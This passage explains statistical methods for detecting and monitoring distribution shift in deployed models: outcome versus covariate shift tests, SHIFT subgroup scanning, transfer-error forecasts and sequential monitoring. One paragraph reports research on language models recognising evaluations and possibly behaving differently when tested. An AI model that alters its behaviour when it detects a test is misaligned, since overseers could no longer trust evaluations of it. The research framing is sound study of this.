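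Leest and colleagues estimate performance but do not test a hypothesis about it. An analyst could resample the source and target cases, recompute the weights each time and compare the interval of estimates with a margin. The interval would account for sampling error but not for wrong assumptions. In the 12-week example, the estimate missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled from the week before. None of the simulated faults caused the fall, and the researchers did not identify the cause. Because outcomes take 37 days to arrive, a company relying on the estimate would not have learned of the problem for more than a month.

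## Is covariate shift the cause, and which cases are affected?

Suppose hospital B has collected outcomes and found that the score makes more mistakes there than in hospital A. Its next step depends on the cause. Hospital B may have more of the patients whose outcomes the score has always predicted badly. Or patients with the same recorded inputs may have different outcomes in the two hospitals, which is called outcome shift. Recalibrating the score could correct for outcome shift but would do little for patients whose outcomes are hard to predict anywhere.

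Let $r_S(x)$ and $r_T(x)$ be the expected loss for patients with inputs $x$ in the source and target domains. Singh and colleagues split the change in risk into two parts:

$$R_T(f) - R_S(f) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_T[r_S(X)] - \mathbb{E}_S[r_S(X)]}_{\text{covariate shift}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_T[r_T(X) - r_S(X)]}_{\text{outcome shift}}.$$

In the earlier age example, 80% of hospital A's patients and 40% of hospital B's are under 70, and in hospital A the score is wrong for 10% of younger patients and 25% of older ones. Suppose in hospital B it is wrong for 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. The overall error rate is then 13% in hospital A and 22% in hospital B. With hospital B's mix of patients and hospital A's error rates, it would be 19%, so covariate shift accounts for 6 of the 9 points and outcome shift for the other 3.

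These shares depend on the order of the calculation. An analyst who changed the error rates first and the patient mix second would attribute 1 point to outcome shift and 8 to covariate shift. Both answers are correct. They differ because the extra errors among older patients raise the overall error rate more in a hospital with more older patients.

Separating the two parts requires labels from both domains, since $r_S$ depends on source outcomes and $r_T$ on target outcomes. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2019) compares its assumptions about shifts to the assumption of no unmeasured confounding in causal studies, which analysts cannot test because the necessary data are missing. Assuming no outcome shift is risky. In a simulation in *Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift* (2023), an estimator based on the covariate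 shift assumption was substantially biased when the distribution of outcomes given inputs also differed between domains.

The domains must also overlap, as in importance weighting, because $r_S$ is undefined for kinds of patient that hospital A never treats. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of outcome shift is ill-defined without overlap and proposes a replacement.

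### Comparing outcomes at the same inputs

Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*, test the null hypothesis that the outcome given the inputs has the same distribution in both domains, $p_S(y \mid x) = p_T(y \mid x)$. The inputs themselves may differ. The test ranks target cases among source cases by a conformity score, a number that measures how typical a case is of the source domain:

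1. Split the labelled cases from each domain into two parts. On the first part, train one classifier to tell the domains apart from the inputs alone, and another to do so from the inputs and outcome together.
2. Use the first classifier to estimate the density ratio $\hat\rho(x)$, and both classifiers to estimate the score $V(x, y) = p_S(y \mid x)/p_T(y \mid x)$. The score is high if the outcome is more common in the source domain among cases with the same inputs.
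3. From the second part, take $K$ target cases and give each one its own batch of $m$ source cases.
4. Compute the weighted rank of each target case $k$ in its batch,
$$U_k = \frac{\sum_{l} \hat\rho(x_l)\,\mathbf{1}\{\hat V_l < \hat V_k\} + \zeta_k\,\hat\rho(x_k)}{\sum_{l} \hat\rho(x_l) + \hat\rho(x_k)},$$
where the sums run over the source cases in the batch and $\zeta_k$ is a random number between 0 and 1. (Source cases with the same score as case $k$ also have their weights multiplied by $\zeta_k$.)
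5. Average the ranks and compute $T = \sqrt{12K}\,(1/2 - \bar U)$. Reject at the 5% level if $T$ is at least 1.645.

If the null hypothesis is true and the inputs have the same distribution in both domains, a target case is equally likely to hold any rank in its batch. The weights restore this property when the input distributions differ, so $U_k$ is uniform, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/12. Suppose patients die more often in hospital B than similar patients do in hospital A. Deaths then have low scores, hospital B's cases include more deaths than the weighted source cases do, and the average rank falls below 1/2.

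For example, the target patient might be an older patient from hospital B with a weight of 3, compared with a batch of three younger patients with weights of 0.5 each and one older patient with a weight of 3. If only two patients in the batch, both younger, have lower scores than the target patient, then $U_k = (1 + 3\zeta_k)/7.5$, which lies between 0.13 and 0.53. If 100 such ranks average 0.44, $T$ is 2.08 and the p-value is about 0.02.

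A badly estimated score reduces the test's power but does not affect its type I error. The density ratio has to be accurate, but hospital B can also use its unlabelled patients to estimate it.

Hu and Lei simulated domains with five inputs, four of which differed in mean between the domains by one standard deviation. When the null hypothesis was false, target outcomes were higher by half the standard deviation of the noise. The table gives the rejection rates at the 5% level with batches of 10 source cases.

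| Classifier | Target cases | Null true | Null false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 200 | 5.5% | 48% |
| | 1,000 | 5.3% | 93% |
| | 5,000 | 6.1% | 100% |
| Neural network | 200 | 5.6% | 50% |
| | 1,000 | 5.2% | 91% |
| | 5,000 | 5.2% | 100% |
| Random forest | 200 | 13.9% | 28% |
| | 1,000 | 35.7% | 79% |
| | 5,000 | 83.3% | 100% |

The random forest estimated the density ratio poorly. When Hu and Lei used the true ratio instead, the test's type I error was 4% to 5%. More data made the problem worse because the error in the weights fell by only about a third, while the number of ranks rose from 38 to 588. With more ranks, the test could detect smaller biases. Even the good results come from favourable conditions, since Hu and Lei removed cases with extreme density ratios.

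A rejection can therefore mean that the outcome given the inputs has changed or that the density ratio is wrong. *WATCH* (2025), which uses similar weighted p-values to monitor models over time, describes its null hypothesis as joint. When Hu and Lei split 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise by air speed, the result depended on how they estimated the density ratio. The median p-value over 1,000 random splits was at most 0.003 with logistic regression but between 0.29 and 0.50 with a neural network. They trust the neural network more here because it better distinguished the two groups' inputs.

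### Correcting for errors in the density ratio

Chen and Lei (2024), in *De-biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing*, reduce the bias from an inaccurate density ratio. They start from a version of the test that compares every source case with every target case. Its statistic estimates

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}\big[\rho(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{V(X, Y) < V(X', Y')\}\big],$$

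where $(X, Y)$ is a source case and $(X', Y')$ a target case. Under the null hypothesis, $\theta$ is 1/2.

The correction uses $\alpha(x)$, the probability that a source case with inputs $x$ has a lower score than a random target case. If the density ratio is right, the weighted average of $\alpha$ over the source inputs equals its plain average over the target inputs. Any gap between them is therefore a sign of error in the weights, and Chen and Lei add it to the statistic:

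$$\hat\rho(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{V(X, Y) < V(X', Y')\} + \hat\alpha(X') - \hat\rho(X)\,\hat\alpha(X).$$

This changes the bias from $\mathbb{E}_S[(\hat\rho - \rho)\,\alpha]$ to $\mathbb{E}_S[(\hat\rho - \rho)(\alpha - \hat\alpha)]$, which averages the product of two errors. Suppose the estimated ratio is 0.1 too high everywhere and $\alpha$ averages about 0.5. The uncorrected bias is then about 0.05. If $\hat\alpha$ is off by 0.05, the corrected bias is 0.005.

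The table shows the results of Chen and Lei's simulations, each with 500 trials. The number of cases excludes those used to estimate the score.

| Inputs | Cases | Type I error, uncorrected | Type I error, corrected | Power, uncorrected | Power, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 250 | 2.0% | 3.4% | 32% | 64% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 1.6% | 4.4% | 98% | 100% |
| 500 | 250 | 61% | 15% | 73% | 61% |
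| 500 | 2,000 | 25% | 7.6% | 100% | 100% |

With five inputs, the bias made the uncorrected test too cautious, so the correction greatly increased its power in small samples. With 500 inputs, the bias caused false rejections, and the correction removed most but not all of them. A p-value of 0.04 from a few hundred cases with that many inputs would still be weak evidence.

Pournaderi (2026) derives a simpler diagnostic in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*. The analyst weights the source cases' prediction errors by the density ratio and uses a KS test to compare them with the errors of labelled target cases. The test can miss an outcome shift that leaves the distribution of errors unchanged. If the analyst has estimated the ratio, they must recompute the weights in every bootstrap round, because holding them fixed gives the wrong null distribution.

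Other recent tests use kernels (*Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings*, 2026) or generative models (*Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models*, 2026). The second paper still describes the problem as challenging, especially with many inputs or several outcomes at once.

An outcome shift can also improve the model's accuracy. If 5% of a group of similar patients die in hospital A but only 3% die in hospital B, a model that predicts survival for all of them makes fewer mistakes in hospital B.

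### When the average hides the change

Suppose 20% of patients in each hospital have diabetes. The score is wrong for 10% of them in hospital A and 20% in hospital B. For everyone else, it is wrong for 15% in hospital A and 12.5% in hospital B. The overall error rate is 14% in both hospitals, so a test of equal risk has no difference to detect, however many patients it uses.

A separate test on the diabetic patients could find the problem. With 1,000 patients per hospital, the model would be wrong for about 20 of 200 diabetic patients in hospital A and 40 of 200 in hospital B, which gives a p-value of about 0.005. If the diabetic patients' inputs have the same distribution in both hospitals, the cause must be an outcome shift.

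This works only if the analyst already suspects diabetes. A search through many subgroups would need a correction for multiple testing.

### SHIFT

Singh and colleagues' SHIFT (Subgroup-scanning Hierarchical Inference Framework for performance drifT) searches for affected subgroups on one part of the data and tests what it finds on the rest. The analyst first fixes a tolerance $\tau$ for the increase in loss and a minimum size for a subgroup, such as 5% of the patients in each domain. SHIFT then tests two null hypotheses:

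- In every large enough subgroup, covariate shift raises the average loss by at most $\tau$.
- In every large enough subgroup, outcome shift raises the average loss by at most $\tau$.

For outcome shift, the test works as follows:

1. On the first part of the data, fit models of the expected loss in each domain, $\hat r_S(x)$ and $\hat r_T(x)$.
2. Select the patients for whom $\hat r_T(x) - \hat r_S(x)$ exceeds $\tau$. These form the candidate subgroup.
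3. On the second part, estimate how far the subgroup's average increase in loss exceeds $\tau$, with a correction for errors in the fitted models similar to Chen and Lei's.
4. Reject the null hypothesis if the excess is significantly above zero.

The test for covariate shift has the same structure, but finding the candidate subgroup is harder because changing the subgroup also changes the mix of patients within it. An irrelevant input, such as height, can produce a false alarm. If hospital B has fewer tall patients, severely ill patients will make up a larger share of its "tall or severely ill" subgroup, even when severe illness is no more common there. Singh and colleagues therefore first remove inputs that are uncorrelated with the loss.

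Splitting the data leaves a smaller sample. In the diabetes example, half of the data would contain about 100 diabetic patients per hospital. If SHIFT had found exactly the right subgroup, a simple one-sided comparison would give a p-value of about 0.02 with no tolerance and 0.16 with a tolerance of 5 points.

If either test rejects, SHIFT looks for the variables responsible. For outcome shift, it tests whether the new outcomes depend only on the patient's original estimated risk and the variable being tested. For covariate shift, it changes the distribution of that variable but keeps the conditional distribution of the other variables given that one the same as in the source domain. The null hypothesis is that this limited change explains the extra loss to within $\tau$ in every large enough subgroup. If the test does not reject, SHIFT flags the variable as a possible explanation. With little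 data the test will seldom reject, so SHIFT may flag many variables unrelated to the problem.

In simulations with 8,000 cases per domain and ten inputs, Singh and colleagues changed either the outcomes or the inputs in one subgroup. The table shows how often each method detected the change. KCI is a kernel test of conditional independence. (The paper gives the number of simulated datasets as 25, but these percentages fit 50.)

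| Change | SHIFT | KCI | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome shift | 56% | 26% | 6% |
| Covariate shift | 94% | 0% | 46% |

Detecting that some subgroup is affected is easier than identifying its members. SHIFT nearly always detected covariate shift, but it recovered the true subgroup with only 42% accuracy, compared with 74% for outcome shift.

In two further simulations, an outcome shift reduced accuracy by 5.9% in the first and a covariate shift reduced it by 5.4% in the second. SHIFT flagged only the one variable that mattered in each. In the second simulation, KS tests also flagged a variable whose distribution had changed but which affected neither the model nor the outcome.

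Singh and colleagues then applied SHIFT to two real models. One predicted public health insurance coverage from 34 variables. They trained it on 3,166 people in Nebraska and tested it on 12,000 in Louisiana, where accuracy was 13.7% lower. SHIFT detected subgroups harmed by each kind of shift. The subgroup for outcome shift contained 50.6% of the Louisiana data and had a 19.4% drop in accuracy. Demographic variables might explain both shifts.

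They used this result to update the model only for the affected subgroup, using only the demographic variables. This raised AUROC from 0.692 to 0.748, while retraining the whole model raised it to 0.730. The 95% confidence intervals for the two updates overlap (0.728 to 0.768 and 0.710 to 0.750), so this is modest evidence that the targeted update is better overall.

The other model predicted unplanned readmissions from 27 variables. Its accuracy fell by 6.1% when it moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves patients with little access to care elsewhere. SHIFT again found both kinds of shift, and the leading explanation for both was the number of emergency department visits. The researchers found that the two hospitals had extracted this variable differently. After they corrected it, the test for covariate shift no longer rejected the null hypothesis. Finding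 a data error that staff could fix is more useful than a p-value, although the corrected test does not prove that the remaining loss was below the tolerance.

### How often does the covariate shift assumption hold?

The insurance and readmission models both had outcome shifts, and larger studies of treatment effects also suggest that differences in inputs seldom explain the whole change in results. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analysed 680 studies from two projects in which 65 sites repeated the same social science experiments, covering 25 hypotheses. For each pair of sites, they predicted the second site's result from the first site's full data and the second site's inputs, such as age, gender and education. They then checked how often the actual result fell inside a 95% prediction interval.

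Intervals that assumed covariate shift contained the result less than 95% of the time. Some did worse than intervals that ignored differences between sites, because the adjustment for covariate shift understated the remaining uncertainty. Jin and colleagues also cite Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues' study of welfare-to-work experiments, in which changes in the inputs explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

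Yet Jin and colleagues also found that, measured in standard deviations, the outcome given the inputs usually shifted less than the inputs did. Both findings can be true because the inputs may have little effect on the outcome. Suppose mean age differs by 0.3 standard deviations between two sites, but age explains 1% of the variance in the outcome. Adjusting for age then moves the predicted mean outcome by 0.03 standard deviations. If the part of the outcome that age does not explain shifts by 0.2 standard deviations, it causes most of the difference between the sites, even though it shifted less than age.

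Jin and colleagues used this pattern to widen the prediction intervals, assuming that the standardised outcome shift was no larger than the standardised input shift. The new intervals reached 95% coverage in most cases and were much narrower than worst-case intervals. They would be too wide to be useful when the inputs differ greatly. In the age example, the share of older patients rises from 20% to 60%, an increase of one standard deviation. The loss has a standard deviation of 0.33 within age groups, so the method would allow the error rate to differ from the reweighted estimate of 19% by up to 33 points in either direction.

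Jin and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings like these replication projects, where researchers tried to follow the same protocol and the differences between sites came from many small accidents. Hospitals do not try to copy each other's staffing, equipment or record-keeping, so an outcome shift between them could be larger than one would predict from their patients' inputs.

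## What do tests in some domains say about the next one?

A developer who sells a risk score to many hospitals needs to know how it will perform in hospitals where nobody has tested it. Testing it on thousands of patients from hospital B helps little, because they all come from one hospital. Suppose the score's error rate averages 14% across hospitals, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With 10,000 patients, the standard error of hospital B's error rate is about 0.35 points, but the next hospital's error rate could still be anywhere from about 8% to 20%.

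The number of tested hospitals sets a simple limit on what the developer can claim. Suppose the developer freezes the score and measures its error rate in $K$ hospitals. If the hospitals are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the next one is equally likely to hold any rank among the $K + 1$. Without ties, the chance that its error rate exceeds all those observed so far is

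$$\frac{1}{K+1}.$$

This risk is 50% after one hospital, 17% after five and 5% after 19, whatever the distribution of error rates. The 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 hospitals that the developer might have tested, so the risk is higher if those 19 happened to be easy ones.

Cluster resampling estimates the uncertainty in the average over hospitals, not the uncertainty for a new hospital. The uncertainty in the average shrinks as the number of hospitals grows, but the differences between individual hospitals remain.

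### Forecasting the error in a new domain

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, apply this idea to learning procedures. The training domains are now random draws too, so the method works as follows:

1. Collect labelled samples from $n$ domains.
2. Train a model on $r$ of them and compute its average loss on one of the others. This is a transfer error.
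3. Repeat for every choice of training and test domains, and pool the transfer errors.
4. Use the $\tau$-quantile of the pooled errors as the upper limit and the $(1-\tau)$-quantile as the lower limit.

If the domains are exchangeable, the new transfer error $e$ satisfies

$$P(e \leq \text{upper limit}) \geq \tau\,\frac{n-r}{n+1}, \qquad P(e \text{ in the interval}) \geq 2\tau\,\frac{n-r}{n+1} - 1.$$

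If each model is trained on a single domain, the transfer errors form a table with a row for each training domain and a column for each test domain. With 44 observed domains and one new one, the table has 1,980 cells off the diagonal, and the new transfer error is equally likely to be any of them. The analyst has only the 1,892 cells that do not involve the new domain, or 43/45 of the total. At least 95% of those cells are at or below their 95th percentile, so the new error is at or below that percentile with a probability of at least $0.95 \times 43/45$, or 91%. The new error falls between the 5th and 95th percentiles with a probability of at least 81%.

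If the analyst uses the largest pooled error as the limit, the probability that the new error exceeds it is at most $(r+1)/(n+1)$. Reducing this bound to 5% takes 39 domains when $r = 1$. For a frozen model trained elsewhere, $r = 0$, so 19 domains are enough.

Andrews and colleagues used the method to compare economic theories with machine learning. Their data came from experiments in which people stated the certain sum of money they valued as much as a lottery with two possible prizes. The domains were 44 groups of subjects, drawn from 14 papers and averaging about 2,750 observations per group. The theories were expected utility, which has one free parameter here, and cumulative prospect theory, which has four and allows for people distorting probabilities. The machine learning methods were a random forest and kernel regression.

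In 38 of the 44 groups of subjects, both machine learning methods had lower cross-validated errors within the group than the theories did. The differences were small, and prospect theory's error was on average 1.06 times the random forest's. Andrews and colleagues then trained each method on one group, tested it on another, and divided the resulting error by the lowest error any method achieved when fitted to the test group itself. The 81% forecast interval for this ratio ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The intervals overlap, so the random forest may do better in a particular new group, but it has a much greater risk of a very large error.

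The random forest did badly mainly when the lotteries changed. In data from 30 countries, where nearly all subjects valued the same 27 lotteries, the methods had indistinguishable forecast intervals for transfer error. In three of the 44 groups, every lottery had the same pair of prizes. A simple decision tree predicted that the random forest's error would be 5.47 times prospect theory's after training on one of these groups, compared with 1.43 times after training on any other group. A theory can extrapolate to new prizes if it describes how people value money, but a random forest has no basis for doing so. Cross-validation within one group would not reveal this weakness, because the training and test cases contain the same kinds of lottery.

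The guarantee also depends on what counts as a domain. Thirty of the 44 groups came from one paper and shared its methods, so they probably resemble each other more than they resemble a group in a new paper. If each paper counts as one domain, $n$ falls to 14 and the guarantee for the same percentiles falls from 81% to 65%. Andrews and colleagues repeated their analysis with each paper as one domain and again found that the machine learning methods transferred worse.

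### When the next domain is not a random draw

Exchangeability is implausible if the tested domains volunteered or somebody selected them. Andrews and colleagues cite Allcott's work on energy conservation experiments, where the characteristics used to choose the sites were related to how well the programme worked there. Similarly, hospitals that agree to test a risk score may have better records than those that later buy it. Exchangeability can also fail over time. If a score's error rate rises every year, next year's will be higher than all the earlier ones, however many years of data the hospital has. A new treatment policy can also make past data unrepresentative of the future.

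Andrews and colleagues provide a weaker guarantee for domains that differ from those observed. It assumes that each kind of domain is between $1/\Gamma$ and $\Gamma$ times as likely to be the new domain as to be one of the observed ones. The analyst reweights the pooled errors in the least favourable way this assumption allows, and the one-sided guarantee becomes $\tau(n-r)/(n+\Gamma^2)$. With 44 domains and $\Gamma = 2$, the guarantee falls from 91% to 85%, and the upper limit usually rises. For every quantile from the median up, prospect theory's worst-case upper limit was no higher than the random forest's at any value of $\Gamma$. But the analyst has to choose $\Gamma$ by judgement, because the observed domains do not show how the next one will differ.

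Tests of language models may also be unrepresentative because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. More test prompts of the same kind would not correct this bias. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal signals of six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 for each. This result does not show that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being in a test changed how often it took covert actions, and another in which such changes had at most small effects on answers. The bias could go in either direction. As *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes, a model may behave well because it detects a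 test, or badly because it detects that its actions have no real consequences.

### Many tests at once

Testing a score separately in 20 hospitals raises the same problem as testing 20 inputs, a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent and nothing has changed. Holm's correction gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and never rejects fewer hypotheses:

1. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest.
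2. Compare the smallest with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, and so on up to $\alpha$ for the largest.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its cut-off, and reject only the hypotheses before it.

For example, tests at five hospitals might give p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.200. Bonferroni's method uses a cut-off of 0.01, so it rejects only the first hypothesis. Holm's method uses cut-offs of 0.01, 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so it rejects the first three.

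To see why this works, let $m_0$ be the number of true null hypotheses. When Holm's procedure first rejects one of them, all $m_0$ are still among the remaining hypotheses, so the cut-off is at most $\alpha/m_0$. The chance that any of them has a p-value that small is at most $m_0 \times \alpha/m_0 = \alpha$, whether or not the tests are independent.

Whether the tests need a correction for multiple testing depends on the claim. A developer who claims that the score is non-inferior in all 20 hospitals needs every test to reject at the 5% level, with no correction, as with the two one-sided tests for equivalence. But if each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, an acceptable score will pass all 20 only about 1% of the time.

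Choosing a model by its p-value also invalidates that p-value. Suppose ten models all perform worse than the original by exactly the non-inferiority margin, and a hospital keeps the one with the smallest p-value. If the tests are independent, this p-value will be below 0.05 about 40% of the time. The hospital can apply Holm's correction to all ten p-values, or test the chosen model on separate patients, as SHIFT does with subgroups.

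Choosing the model with the largest p-value in a test of equal risk is even worse. If ten models have all deteriorated and each test has 80% power, at least one will pass about 89% of the time. Holm's correction makes rejection harder, so even more deteriorated models pass. The hospital should test for non-inferiority instead.

### Testing as the data arrive

A hospital that monitors its score may test again every month. Suppose the risk has not changed and the hospital tests all the data collected so far after each of ten equally large batches. An ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level will reject at least once about 19% of the time, compared with 40% for ten independent tests, because each test reuses the earlier data. If the hospital continues indefinitely, it will almost certainly reject eventually. The p-value is valid for a sample size fixed in advance, but a hospital that stops at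 the first significant result chooses its sample size because the data look bad at that point.

A Bonferroni correction over time is valid but can waste much of the data. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas allowed half of the total error probability at the first test, a quarter at the second, an eighth at the third and so on. They simulated yes-or-no data with a mean of 0.6 and tested after every 25 cases. The lower confidence bound stopped approaching the observed mean because the cut-offs became stricter as fast as the estimate became more precise. With these settings, the bound stays at least 11 percentage points below the mean however much data arrives. Shrinking the allowance more slowly solves this problem, but their preferred method still gave tighter bounds.

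That method uses a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all valid together. If $L_t$ is the lower bound on the target risk after $t$ cases, then

$$P(R_T(f) < L_t \text{ for any } t) \leq \delta_T.$$

One way to construct such a sequence is to imagine a gambler who bets that the score's error rate is above some value, say 13%. The gambler starts with £1. Each wrong prediction multiplies the total by 1.87, and each right one multiplies it by 0.87. If the true error rate is 13%, the expected multiplier is 1, so the game is fair. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the gambler ever reaching £20 is at most 1/20. The hospital can check the total after every patient and reject an error rate of 13% or less if it reaches £20. Playing the same game for every possible error rate, and excluding those for which the total reaches £20, gives the confidence sequence.

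If the true error rate is 25%, reaching £20 takes about 60 patients. If it is 16%, these stakes are too high and the gambler tends to lose money. Reaching £20 at that error rate takes about 800 patients even with the best stakes. Practical methods adjust the stakes using earlier results.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow for uncertainty in the source risk. Their test computes an upper confidence bound on the source risk from held-out source cases, and gives a warning when the lower bound on the target risk exceeds that upper bound by more than the tolerance. The chance of ever giving a false warning is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities. The test requires a bounded loss and independent cases. The target distribution may keep changing, but the test then applies to the running average of the target risk.

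In an experiment on handwritten digits, with the test's tolerance set to 10 percentage points, shifting the digits sideways or vertically consistently triggered warnings. The other two distortions, motion blur and zigzag lines, did not, although they arguably look worse to a person.

A running average is slow to reflect recent changes. If a score has an error rate of 10% for 1,000 patients and then 20%, the average does not pass 13% until about 430 patients later, even ignoring sampling error. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a way to start a new test at every time step, so that old data do not dilute a recent change. This weakens the guarantee against false alarms. If each test has a 5% error probability, the average time to a false alarm could be as short as 20 steps.

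### Monitoring with few labels or none

The gambler needs to know whether each prediction was right, but outcomes may take months to arrive. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, instead use a second model to predict which cases will have large errors. They use labelled source data to choose a threshold for that model's predictions, then monitor the share of target cases above it.

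Suppose the second model flags 10% of hospital A's patients: 8% with large errors and 2% with small ones. In hospital B it flags 18%. If false flags are still at most 2% of all patients, at least 16% of hospital B's patients have large errors, twice the share flagged correctly in hospital A. But if false flags have risen to 10%, the share flagged correctly is still 8% and the alarm is false. The guarantee therefore assumes that false flags do not become more common, which a hospital cannot check without labels.

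Amoukou and colleagues found that false flags usually stayed under control even when the second model predicted the size of errors poorly. In simulated shifts on four datasets, their test detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, when given the predicted errors directly, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The comparison somewhat favours the new test, because each method's own version with true labels determined which shifts counted as harmful. Of 7,273 shifts, 2,971 counted as harmful for the new test and 1,218 for the other, and false alarms are less likely when more shifts count as harmful.

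The second comparison used the same definition of harm for both tests. Amoukou and colleagues trained models to predict income in each American state in 2014 and applied them to other states and years. The new test detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. The direct substitution detected only 1% of harmful shifts.

Later work has extended these tests. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) covers models that keep adapting to new data while in use. *WATCH* builds on conformal test martingales, which accumulate evidence as cases arrive. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes *WATCH*'s weighted version of these martingales as a way to handle distribution shift explicitly.

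A few labels can make monitoring more reliable. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on images with gradually increasing noise, using one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The running risk passed the tolerance at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, and Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, which used only the labelled images, raised one at about step 800. A method without labels raised no alarm during the experiment. When they monitored a language model that answered questions, the running risk passed the tolerance at step 280, and the two tests raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530, respectively. Using the unlabelled cases as well brought the alarm forward by about 30 to 40 steps, but most of the delay remained. These experiments allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25% by default, and a stricter limit would have delayed the alarms further.
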